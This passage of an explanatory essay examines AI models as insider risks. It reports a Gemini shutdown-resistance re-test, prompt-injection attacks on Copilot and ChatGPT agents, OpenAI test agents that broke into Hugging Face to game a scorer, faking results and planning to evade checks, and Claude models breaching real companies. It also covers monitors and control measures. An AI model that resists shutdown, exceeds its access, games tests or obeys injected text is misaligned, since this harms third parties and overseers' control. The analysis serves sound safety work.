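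Google DeepMind therefore classes the result as evidence of accident risk, in which unclear instructions cause harm that nobody intended, and not of misalignment. It uses "misalignment" only for a model that pursues its own agenda. In the broader sense of the word, disabling a shutdown script is misaligned whatever the reason.

### How much the clearer instruction proves

One objection is that the instruction was clear enough before the researchers improved it. A commenter on *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* compared the model to someone taking a math quiz who has been told to give up the pen if anyone comes to take it. Few people would respond by hiding the pen. Gemini did not immediately comply with a similar order in 16 percent of runs.

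The researchers replied that an escape room is a better comparison, since a player who hears that taking the key will end the game might assume the announcement is part of the puzzle. Gemini's written reasoning supports this reply. In 89 percent of the runs where the model had advance notice and still did not comply, its reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. Another copy of Gemini did the counting, and people checked a sample of its judgments. The explanation isn't entirely reassuring to a deployer, because a model may also mistake a real order for a puzzle.

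The stronger objection, from the same discussion, is that a clear instruction can stop a model from acting on a reason without removing the reason. A model may work out that it cannot finish its task if someone turns it off, and still comply because it gives more weight to an explicit order. It would then behave exactly like a model that had misunderstood the original instruction and now understood. The new wording also settled which instruction took priority and stressed the importance of the shutdown. Repeating the original order more forcefully, without ranking it against the math task, would help to separate these effects.

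The participants agreed that nearly any goal gives an agent some reason to avoid being turned off, an idea called instrumental convergence. They disagreed about how much this matters when the goal comes only from the current instructions. One researcher argued that operators could then keep the model safe by instructing it to put people's decisions to stop it first. His critic replied that a model that concludes in every session that it should avoid being turned off is about as dangerous as one with a permanent goal of survival. Who is right depends on whether models will keep following such priorities as they become more capable, which tests on 2025 models cannot show.

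Palisade agreed with much of the re-test. It said it had never attributed the behavior to a general wish to survive and that it also thought the models were trying to finish their tasks. It disagreed about how completely the clearer instruction had solved the problem. In its follow-up, Palisade changed the wording of the instructions and moved them between the user's message and the system prompt, and some resistance remained. Google DeepMind tried Palisade's wording in its own environment and confirmed that it worked less well than Google DeepMind's. Palisade replied that even Google DeepMind's exact wording had not eliminated resistance in every model it tested.

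By a standard statistical rule, zero failures in 1,000 runs is also compatible with a true failure rate as high as about 0.3 percent. For the 500 runs with OpenAI's models, the rate could be as high as about 0.6 percent. Google DeepMind acknowledges that resistance might reappear with more runs or in a modified test.

The experiment is still good evidence against stubborn defiance, at least in these models and this setting. In the blackmail study, by contrast, a plain prohibition reduced the harmful behavior but did not end it. An operator who sees an agent resist a shutdown should therefore try the clearer instruction first, and take continued resistance much more seriously. Operators also need a shutdown mechanism that doesn't depend on anything the agent can edit, because they can't foresee every conflict between a task and an order to stop.

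### Prompt injection and the Copilot flaw

An outsider can also turn an agent into the equivalent of a compromised insider, usually by prompt injection, or hiding instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email, a web page or a document. A language model receives its deployer's instructions, the user's request and any retrieved documents as one sequence of text. It has learned to treat some parts as instructions and others as information, but it can mistake one for the other, and the attacker writes the hidden text to cause that mistake.

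In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their company's emails and files. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) outlines the attack Aim's researchers demonstrated. An outsider sent an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. Copilot retrieved the email while gathering material for an answer and followed the instructions. It then collected other data it could access and encoded them in a request to an address the attacker could observe.

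The employee did not have to click on anything or do anything unusual. *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study of the flaw, calls it the first real-world attack of this kind on an AI product in use. Microsoft rated the severity 9.3 out of 10, and the US government's vulnerability database rated it 7.5. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said it knew of no attack on a customer.

Copilot was in much the same position as the Twitter employees who took a call from a fake help desk. Resetting passwords worked at Twitter, but it would have failed here because nobody had stolen one. Copilot used its own access for the attacker and would have done so again for the next one. Treating it as a malicious insider would not have helped either, because it had no aim of its own to correct.

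Developers can make a model better at recognizing hostile text, much as companies train staff to spot phishing. Keegan Hines and colleagues at Microsoft tested one such method in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024). They marked or transformed outside text so that the model could tell it apart from its instructions, which cut the success rate of attacks from more than 50 percent to less than 2 percent. Even at 2 percent, an attacker who made 50 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 64 percent of the time. The real odds may be worse for the defender, because attackers can adapt. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to 12 published defenses and defeated most of them more than 90 percent of the time.

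The more dependable remedy is to limit what a deceived agent can do. Simon Willison, the software developer whose weblog covered the blackmail test, notes that this kind of theft requires an agent to have access to private data, exposure to text from outsiders, and a way to send information out, so removing any one of these stops it. A company could keep outsiders' emails out of the material Copilot searches, give it only the files a task requires, or block requests to unknown addresses. Each option makes the assistant less useful, and a company that wants it to answer customers' emails from internal records needs all three capabilities. Such a company can still require a person to approve outgoing messages, though someone who approves hundreds a day may stop reading them.

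Investigators also need to know what the agent read. Without a record of the hostile email, Copilot's request would look like an insider copying confidential data to an outside address. In a similar attack called ShadowLeak, researchers used hidden text in an email to make ChatGPT's Deep Research agent search a Gmail inbox and send data to a web address. The request came from the AI service rather than the user's computer, so the employer's own logs might have had no trace of it. The researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and a fix followed in early August.

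## The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, and the inquiry into their motive

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents worked together for days and often wrote that the attack went beyond their task, so a misreading like the one that may explain the deleted SaaStr database can't account for it. They also don't seem to have wanted to hurt Hugging Face.

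The best evidence of the agents' motive is in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, conducted the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. OpenAI published its own technical report the same day, August 26.

### From a test to an attack

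The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can attack software. Each agent gets a target program with a specified flaw, and must use that flaw to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the break-in worked. OpenAI had switched off its usual cybersecurity safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It had meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other. Most of the agents that joined the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not intend to release. About 5 percent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

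Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. The ExploitGym paper estimates that the specified flaw is useless in 30 to 40 percent of the targets, and OpenAI found 198 of the 898 tasks that no model had ever solved. These made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents later discussed among themselves.

OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on July 7. The next day, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible asked for ideas in a shared service where other agents could see the request. Some answered, and by July 13 about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board. They assigned each other work and developed rules for claiming a job or vetoing a risky step.

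On July 10 one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them. The main attack began the next morning. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents that had already spent at least four hours on the board joined it. Agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and copied four private code repositories. Early on July 12 many of them, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment for reasons METR could not establish. Hugging Face shut out the rest on July 13.

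### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the intrusion to an autonomous system of AI agents, but the company didn't know whose. On July 17 OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attacker had reached OpenAI's data.

Two days later a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems, and staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs. On July 20 they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials in response to the attack. OpenAI told the public about the attack on July 21, and by July 25 it had stopped all training and use of the research model.

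The attack had technical precursors, as human sabotage often does. Agents in training had been leaving each other notes since May, and an OpenAI team noticed some of this late that month. On June 27 an alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the shared service as a message board, but the on-call responders advised that the run could continue. By July 5 responders had found that agents had taken administrator control of the service. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed the tests on July 7. The company admits that its incident response leaders had not understood what the messages between agents meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these precursors as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

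OpenAI now runs a monitor that reads agents' reasoning as they work, and estimates that the monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. An employer seldom gets to read a saboteur's plans in advance, but OpenAI could have done so, because the agents' plans were in its records and nobody was reading them.

### What the investigators could read

The METR and Redwood investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had the contents of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works). They estimate that this material covered a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board.

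These chains of thought are better evidence than the Replit agent's confession because the agents wrote them before acting. They also seem unguarded, since agents used them to plan how to deceive the automated scorer, and METR found none that disguised its reasoning to fool that scorer. But a model's written reasoning may not include everything that influences what it does.

Most of the transcripts were very long, and no person could have read them all, so the investigators had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol search and sort them, and checked samples by hand. GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered some of the attackers, and METR found that it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading. For example, one attacker had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a label that made it look like routine diagnostics. The copy analyzing that transcript did not make clear that this was deceptive,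 and a second copy suggested that the first had overstated the problem, since the other agents on the board had approved the step. METR noticed no outright lies in the analysis but says it can't rule them out.

OpenAI also had considerable control over the inquiry. It set the dates, agreed on the questions, supplied the data, could remove confidential material, and allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts from the chains of thought. METR states that it disclosed in the report any removal important to its conclusions. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

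### Why METR thinks the agents were after the scorer

METR argues mainly that the agents had little need for stolen answers, because within hours of the first message they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the research paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check their transcripts and fail anyone who had obtained the flag without using the specified flaw. They spent the following days looking for ways to make a cheat look legitimate. They hoped that records of earlier runs, stored on Hugging Face, would show how the scoring worked.

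The agents attacked Hugging Face largely to get around a check they believed the scorer made. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so an agent could have passed by just submitting the flag.

METR also had GPT-5.6 Sol label the reasons 100 agents gave for joining during the busiest hour on July 11. An agent could have more than one reason.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
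| To learn about the scorer or get access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| To explore in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Another agent had assigned the work | 25 |
| To reset the target program | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

When the software had to pick one main reason for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 percent and solutions or records for about 30 percent. METR did not have time to check these labels carefully, and it notes that the two reasons are hard to separate, since an agent might want another agent's records to learn how the scorer had treated them. It concludes cautiously that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by an interest in the scorer. A careful rereading could change the split considerably, but it would be much less likely to overturn the broader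 finding that nearly all the agents were trying to pass the test, because the messages they sent each other over several days also support it.

### Where the accounts differ

OpenAI drew partly on METR's work but gave a simpler motive, writing that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". It calls this reward hacking, or earning a reward in a way the designers did not intend. Fortune (2026) had also reported in July that the models were looking for answers, but suggested that they might not have considered it cheating. In METR's transcripts, however, the agents discussed at length how to keep the scorer from noticing, which contradicts that suggestion.

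Timing may explain part of the disagreement. OpenAI's account starts in May, when agents were searching for files missing from their tasks, and on July 8 agents were still asking for test material hosted on Hugging Face. METR's 100 agents joined on July 11, when instructions for producing the flags were already on the board. According to *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that appear to hold challenges and solutions from ExploitGym and a similar test, CyberGym. An agent would have wanted these whether it was after answers or clues about the scoring, so what the agents took doesn't settle the question.

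Neither motive fully explains why agents helped each other at their own expense. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their chance of passing, because the results would help the others. One agent with a large remaining budget hesitated, decided that its score was probably lost anyway, and concluded, "Sacrifice rational." A model that cared only about its own reward would have had little reason to take part. OpenAI thinks this behavior came from training in which models worked together through an official collaboration tool.

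OpenAI's review of that training also suggests where the cheating came from. OpenAI had sometimes unknowingly rewarded the research model for copying a hidden answer or using infrastructure it wasn't supposed to touch, and such behavior became more common as training went on.

### Which kind of insider?

The agents were not accidental insiders. METR found no agent that had concluded the attack was an intended part of the task. One wrote that the user "only authorizes target server, not HF [Hugging Face] infra".

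The agents broke rules to finish a task, as negligent insiders do. But they broke into Hugging Face themselves, whereas the Veterans Affairs analyst only accepted the risk that someone else would commit a burglary.

The agents were not compromised or recruited insiders either, at least as those terms apply to people. Messages on the board worked much like instructions, and a quarter of the 100 agents joined partly because another agent had given them a job. But the messages came from other agents that OpenAI had launched, mostly copies of the same model, and no outsider was directing them.

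That leaves the malicious insider. The agents look guilty by most of the signs investigators use to infer a person's intent, since they knew the limits of their task, prepared for days and hid what they were doing. At least a fifth of them showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained faked results, all apparently small tests. Agents also often planned how to avoid automated security checks.

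The agents aimed this concealment almost entirely at software, however. METR found only rare and weak signs of agents trying to hide from people. The clearest was mislabeled code, such as the supposed diagnostics. Some agents showed restraint, but they were exceptions. One could have deleted or restarted Hugging Face's servers but decided not to on ethical grounds, though it kept using the stolen credentials. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to a dataset, and a third refused to take part in the attack. In all the transcripts, METR found between three and six cases of an agent considering whether to alert a human, but none of those agents did. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then justified continuing with "task impossible, peers doing it".

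The Wells Fargo scandal of 2016 is a closer human parallel than any of the earlier cases. Under pressure from sales targets that many could not meet honestly, employees of the American bank had opened as many as two million accounts without customers' permission. They generally knew it was wrong and saw colleagues doing it, but presumably few wanted to harm the customers. The bank fired about 5,300 people, and regulators fined it.

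The bank's employees profited, though, because they kept their jobs or earned bonuses. Whether the agents were malicious insiders therefore depends on whether a passing score counts as profit to a model. If it does, the agents were committing something like fraud against OpenAI, which would have recorded abilities its models did not have. If it doesn't, they had nothing to gain and were pursuing OpenAI's target by means it had forbidden. Either way, their lack of hostility toward Hugging Face doesn't rule out that they were trying to deceive OpenAI.

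OpenAI has since run preliminary experiments in which it gave models the system prompt and surrounding software that its customers get. The models' tendency to attack infrastructure outside the task fell more than a hundredfold. If they had a settled wish to break into other companies, this change would probably not have reduced the attacks so much. But after a hundredfold drop, a company running tens of thousands of agents would still see some attacks.

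METR's inquiry left open whether the agents would have done something worse if they had thought it would help. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation should examine this question and the training that produced the behavior, and could take weeks or months. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot".

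### Insiders at which company?

The agents were outsiders to Hugging Face, with no authorized access. They got in partly by using other people's credentials, which makes them masqueraders in the older terminology. Hugging Face could only defend itself as it would against any hacker.

The agents were insiders at OpenAI in a narrow sense. OpenAI had given them computing power and access to the shared service, and they used that access to harm the company. Their activity knocked the service offline on July 4, and on July 19 agents gained administrator control over part of OpenAI's cloud systems. But OpenAI had meant to seal them off, and had never trusted them as Eaton trusted Davis Lu. Even so, the measures that could have stopped the attack at its source were the ones employers use for insiders, such as limiting access, watching for warning signs and being willing to halt the work when one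 appears.

An employer may also have to answer for what its insider does to others. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, asked why prosecutors weren't charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US computer crime law. He compared the attack to the Morris worm, a self-copying program that disabled thousands of computers after a graduate student released it in 1988. An appeals court upheld the student's conviction because he had intended the unauthorized access, even if he had not intended the damage. The agents' reasoning would seem to meet that standard, but the law applies to people and companies, and there is no evidence that anyone at OpenAI intended the access. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, as believing "there was no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. He was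 speaking about the company's intent, not the agents'.

### Anthropic's models and the targets they took for simulations

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model attacks a practice target. Anthropic had meant the targets to be fictional and the environment to be closed, but the models could reach the internet. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model might have had internet access and found six that were affected.

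Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* dates the earliest incident to April and reports that Anthropic began its review on July 23, suspended its cybersecurity tests the same day and notified the organizations on July 27. The models involved were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model, all of which had wrongly assumed they were still in a simulation.

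If the models assumed that, their first steps were mistakes, like those of a security tester whose employer sends him to break into the wrong building. He means to break in, but he thinks he has permission. This excuse doesn't apply to the OpenAI agents, because they knew that Hugging Face was a real company outside their task. The blame for a wrong address also falls mainly on whoever supplied it. An outside partner had provided the test environment, but Anthropic said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone".

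The excuse holds only until the tester sees evidence that the target is real. Paganini (2026), in *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations*, reports that the three models behaved differently once there was such evidence. A model that stops at that point has made an honest mistake. One that considers the evidence and carries on is at best negligent, and one that accepts the evidence and carries on is acting as the OpenAI agents did.

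It is harder to judge whether a model's belief was reasonable than whether a person's was. Developers routinely place models in realistic fictional settings, so a model has some reason to suspect that a strange situation is a test. When Google DeepMind's Gemini was told that it was about to be shut down, it often reasoned that the message might be part of the puzzle. A model with this habit can explain away nearly any sign that a target is real, and it would keep making the same mistake in ordinary use, where the targets are real. Developers therefore can't rely on a model to notice when it is no longer in a test. They have to make sure that a practice environment can't reach anything real, and instruct the model to stop and ask if it sees signs that it has reached a real system.

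Anthropic's account is based on its own reading of its models' transcripts, so it deserves some of the caution that applies to METR's use of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic did treat the incidents as more than a configuration error. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, records that the company temporarily halted AI training and strengthened its security procedures.

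## The proposal to put AI models under insider-risk programs

In June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Apollo Research proposed that the US government treat AI models as insider risks. Apollo tests whether AI models deceive the people who run them. In their memorandum, Pistillo and colleagues propose that government agencies and contractors test and monitor the models they use for sensitive work, much as they vet and monitor staff with security clearances. An agency could do most of this without deciding whether a model can be malicious. It would still have to decide which kind of insider to prepare for, and there are good arguments for and against choosing the malicious kind.

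### A test that does not require malice

Pistillo and colleagues reduce the government's definitions of insider risk to two elements. An insider has authorized access to information, networks, staff or other critical resources, and takes an action that can damage national security, intentionally or not. A spy meets this test, and so does a clerk who leaves classified papers on a train. An AI model that disclosed a classified file would also meet it, whatever the reason.

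The proposal's evidence of AI models' access comes mostly from the US military. Its AI platform, GenAI.mil, had reached more than 1.3 million users, AI models were running on classified networks, and staff could build agents that worked with the military's most sensitive unclassified data.

Pistillo and colleagues match harmful actions that AI models have taken in tests to offenses that insider-risk programs already recognize. A model that secretly reports its operator to outsiders would be leaking. One that copies itself to another computer might be stealing government property. One that tampers with a system would be committing sabotage or, at best, causing an accidental cyber incident. Ordinary mistakes could also cause "spills", the government's term for accidental disclosures. They caution that a model that misbehaves in a staged test will not necessarily do so in real use.

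They conclude that the insider risk from AI models is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. This is reasonable as a claim about damage, because a leaked file is just as public whoever leaked it. But they also write that the models have become functionally indistinguishable from human personnel, and their evidence doesn't support that. It covers what people and models can do, but not why they do it, what would stop them or how a manager would notice. Protection depends on the cause of the damage, so an archive needs different safeguards against arson and burst pipes, though either can destroy it.

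The memorandum's main legal finding is that most US insider-risk rules refer to "a person" or to "personnel", so an agency's insider program may not have to cover its AI models. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that models could therefore be a greater risk than staff, whom those programs do cover. Their conclusion follows only if ordinary security rules for software and networks leave most of the risk from models uncovered.

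They recommend three measures at a minimum:

- testing each model adversarially, in conditions like those in which the agency will use it
- monitoring it continuously, and reporting and blocking misaligned actions
- adding controls that would prevent harm even if a model got past the tests and the monitoring

The memorandum also recommends that agencies define in advance which behavior would cost a model its access, and how to revoke that access and review the case. All three measures resemble the treatment of cleared staff. The memorandum cites CISA's advice to engage with a person who seems to be heading toward a harmful act, but none of the measures corresponds to this advice. Apollo has a stake in the first recommendation, because it tests models for developers.

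### Replacing "person" with "entity"

Paul Martin, a specialist in protective security, and Sarah Mercer, of Britain's Alan Turing Institute, had already raised the idea in January 2025 in *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a commentary for the Royal United Services Institute, a defense think tank. They define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and say the definition works for AI if "entity" replaces "person". They divide protection into measures taken before trusting someone, such as vetting, and measures taken afterwards, such as monitoring, with governance supporting both. They think the same division would work for AI systems.

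Martin and Mercer expected AI insiders to be harder to catch than human ones, because an AI system can absorb more information about how others get caught. The Hugging Face attack only partly supports this expectation. OpenAI's agents planned how to evade automated checks, but in records that OpenAI could have read.

Martin and Mercer's longer paper, *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), is more cautious about motive. It proposes describing human and AI insiders on the same five scales: how deliberate the harm is, how far an outsider directs it, how well the insider hides it, when the insider first becomes inclined to cause harm, and how much access the insider has. Scales suit AI models better than fixed types because an analyst can record that OpenAI's agents hid their actions from software but hardly at all from people.

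Martin and Mercer also warn that apparent deceit may be an unintended result of ambiguous instructions. In one experiment they cite, a model made a stock trade on an insider tip, although its managers disapproved of insider trading, and then hid its reasons from its manager. They suggest that the model did not understand that it is best to do what management says, which would be obvious to most people. This explains the trade better than the cover-up, because a model that had missed the point of the disapproval would have had less reason to hide what it did.

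In September 2026, CISA published the first revision of its *Insider Threat Mitigation Guide* since 2020. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the new material on AI covers its use to manipulate or deceive. SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) notes that the guide leaves out the risk from AI systems themselves, which several security executives thought was the more urgent problem. One of them, Rex Booth of SailPoint, said that "insider" now includes AI agents. SailPoint sells software for managing accounts and permissions, so it would benefit if more employers agreed.

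Parts of the guide still apply to an AI agent. According to ExecutiveGov, CISA expects a good program to control and track access to limit both deliberate and accidental harm. An employer can apply that guidance to an agent's account without modification. CISA also expects a program to work directly with people who may be moving toward harmful behavior, which has no obvious equivalent for software.

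### Google DeepMind's four kinds of risk

Google DeepMind had already sorted AI risks partly by intent. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) considers how future AI systems that match the top 1 percent of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical work could seriously harm humanity. It groups the risks by remedy, as insider-threat specialists do.

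| Risk | What happens | Main source of the danger | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user deliberately directs the system to cause harm | The user is an adversary | Keep dangerous abilities away from bad actors |
| Misalignment | The system knowingly causes harm its developer did not intend | The system is an adversary | Train it under better supervision, and contain it in case that fails |
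| Mistakes | The system causes harm without realizing it | The world is complicated | Ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and gradual release |
| Structural risks | Several people, organizations or systems interact harmfully, and no single one is at fault | Incentives and culture | New norms and institutions |

The line between misalignment and mistakes depends on what the system knew, and Shah and colleagues use "knowingly" very broadly. Their definition covers a model with an "instinctive" bias and one that training has taught to believe honestly that a harmful action is good, so their adversary need not be malicious in the ordinary sense. Terry Childs would be an adversary on either account of his motives, because he knowingly withheld the passwords. The Replit agent's case would be misalignment if it knew the database was live, and a mistake if it thought the database was an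 empty test copy. Shah and colleagues accept that many real cases will mix several kinds of risk.

For misalignment, Google DeepMind recommends treating the model like an "untrusted insider", with restricted access, logging, audits and alerts for unusual behavior. It notes that an AI system usually does a narrower job than an employee, so its operator can restrict it more precisely. It sets mistakes aside because ordinary safety engineering has already made it very unlikely that a human mistake will seriously harm humanity. Mistakes matter more to a company that runs coding agents, whose typical loss is a deleted database. Google DeepMind attributed most of the events it flagged among its own coding agents to misreading or overeagerness.

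### The case for assuming malice

A deployer that prepares for a hostile agent also protects itself against many careless ones. If an agent can't write to the live database, it can't destroy the records deliberately or by mistake. The reverse isn't true, because a hostile agent would ignore a reminder in its instructions that may help a careless one.

Developers can test safeguards on the same principle. In a control evaluation, as Shah and colleagues call it, testers train or instruct a model to attempt a harmless stand-in for real damage, then check whether the safeguards stop it. Safeguards that stop a model trying to get past them will probably also stop one that runs into them by accident, so a deployer can prepare without first settling what goals the model has.

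The overlap has limits, though. The Northern Ireland police employees did only what their permissions allowed, and an agent can likewise put a wrong figure in a report it is supposed to write. Access controls and alerts for suspicious behavior would miss that error, but an independent check of the figures would probably catch it. Preparing for malice also slows everyday work, and an agent that must wait for a person to approve each step may not save any time.

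A second argument is that a model with a hidden hostile goal would behave well until it had an opportunity worth taking. Suppose a deployer thinks there is a 1 percent chance that its model is like this. After a year of good behavior, the chance is still about 1 percent, because an honest model and a patient hostile one would both have behaved well. The deployer has learned a lot about the model's competence but almost nothing about whether it is hostile. CERT's trust trap works the same way, since an employer that sees no trouble monitors less.

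A new employee could also hide a harmful goal behind good behavior, but employers come to trust people because they know from long experience that few spend years pretending in order to do harm. Nobody has comparable experience with AI models. Still, the fact that a model could behave well while hiding a harmful goal doesn't show that any particular model has one. To learn more, a deployer needs evidence the model can't easily fake, such as results from tests it doesn't recognize as tests or from an examination of its internal workings. Shah and colleagues consider the study of those workings too immature to provide such evidence.

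Falsely suspecting a model also does less harm than falsely suspecting a person. An innocent engineer may lose his career, whereas suspending an innocent AI agent only delays its users' work. This difference justifies acting on much weaker evidence against a model than would be fair against a person, but it does not show that the model is malicious.

### No debts, grievances or careers

CERT's model of sabotage and Shaw and Sellers's critical path both start with a person's troubles, such as debt, divorce or being passed over for promotion. An AI model has none of these. Martin and Mercer note that AI systems also don't complain about their work-life balance or hold grudges against managers. An insider program that looks for such signs would not find them in an AI model.

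Legal penalties also lose their deterrent effect when the insider is a model. DLA Piper lists society's penalties for wrongdoers, including fines, imprisonment, loss of licenses and orders to pay compensation. A model can't pay a fine or serve a sentence, so a court would have to penalize the company behind it. That may make companies more careful, as the fine on the Northern Ireland police was meant to do, but it doesn't give the model a reason to behave.

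Defenders of the malicious template can answer that only the behavioral half of the old advice fails for models. Technical precursors still apply, and OpenAI had several before its agents attacked. Some working conditions also seem to affect models the way triggering events affect people. Examples are the threat of replacement and the conflicting goals in Anthropic's blackmail study, and the impossible tasks in OpenAI's test. A deployer can look for impossible tasks, contradictory instructions and announcements that the model is about to be wiped.

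This kind of monitoring resembles Shaw and Sellers's attention to the employer's own conduct. Its findings are easier to act on, because a deployer can withdraw an impossible task in a minute, while a manager can seldom undo a reorganization.

### Many copies of one insider

Davis Lu was one saboteur among Eaton's thousands of employees. When an organization runs ten thousand copies of a model, every copy has the same training, so if that training has produced a tendency to cheat, they all have it. A fault that appears in one task in a thousand would appear about ten times a day if the organization ran ten thousand tasks daily.

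Some of the standard defenses against malicious insiders work less well against a misaligned model. The rule that two people must approve a dangerous action works because two employees seldom share a motive, but a second copy of the same model may approve an action for the same reason the first proposed it. Shah and colleagues warn that a misaligned model used as a monitor might choose not to report another model's misconduct. The monitor should therefore be a person, a simple program or a model with a different origin. Dismissal also stops working. Coinbase could remove a bribed support agent and keep the honest ones, but replacing one copy of a model with another does not remove the misalignment.

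Shared training has advantages too. Testing one copy provides evidence about all of them, whereas a background check on one employee reveals nothing about the next. A developer can also correct a fault in every copy. Copies also don't always act alike, because each has its own instructions and record of the task. One of OpenAI's agents refused to join the attack while others were planning it.

The organization may also have created the disposition. Eaton may have handled Lu badly, but it did not shape his character, whereas OpenAI trained its research model and sometimes rewarded it for cheating without realizing it. A developer in that position has little reason to think of itself mainly as the victim of a traitor, because its most important remedy is to change how it trains the model. A deployer that buys access to someone else's model is more like a company that hires a contractor through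 an agency. It can't change how the model was trained, so its main options are limiting access, monitoring and choosing another supplier.

### Wrong goals or erratic failures

If most failures come from confusion, treating them as malice leads to the wrong remedy. When Google DeepMind's researchers clarified a shutdown instruction, Gemini complied every time. An operator who assumed malice might have added monitoring and left the confusing instruction in place.

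Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure how far models fail by consistently doing the wrong thing and how far they fail erratically. They used a standard statistical method that divides error into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is the error in a model's average answer to a question, and variance is how much its individual answers scatter around that average. Hägele and colleagues call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It is 0 for a model that fails the same way every time and approaches 1 as the failures become inconsistent.

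The hypothetical cases below show how the measure works. Each model answers the same multiple-choice question 30 times, and the correct answer is A. The figures use the squared-error version, which is easy to calculate by hand. Hägele and colleagues mainly used a different version but report that both gave similar results.

| Answers in 30 tries | Share wrong | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|
| B every time | 100% | 0% |
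| A 15 times, B 15 times | 50% | 50% |
| A 15 times, B, C and D 5 times each | 50% | 67% |
| A 27 times, B 3 times | 10% | 90% |

In the third case, the answer shares are 1/2, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/6. The squared bias is (1 − 1/2)² + 3 × (1/6)² = 1/3. The variance is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares, or 2/3, and the total error is 1. The model in the second case is wrong just as often, but its wrong answers are all the same, so less of its error counts as variance.

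Hägele and colleagues applied the measure to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Chinese Qwen3 models. They generally collected at least 30 answers per question. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs that automatic tests could check, and questions about AI safety.

Their clearest result is that models failed more erratically on tasks where they reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions require more reasoning, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate as the short ones, but their errors were more erratic.

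The effect of model size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models failed more consistently than smaller ones on easy questions, but their failures on the hardest questions were equally or slightly more erratic. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. As model size increased, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that the models learned the right target sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily.

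Hägele and colleagues expect future failures to resemble industrial accidents more often than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If so, the unintentional insider would be the better template, and one remedy would be to ask a model the same question several times and combine its answers. When the researchers averaged several of o4-mini's answers, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers and bias did not change. Averaging can therefore correct an erratic model but not one with a wrong goal. It also can't undo an irreversible action, such as deleting files with no backup.

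They make an important exception for badly designed training. If a developer rewards the wrong thing, a more capable model will pursue it more reliably, and bias will come to dominate. This seems to have happened at OpenAI, where the great majority of the agents that had spent hours on the message board joined the attack.

### Can the measure detect a saboteur?

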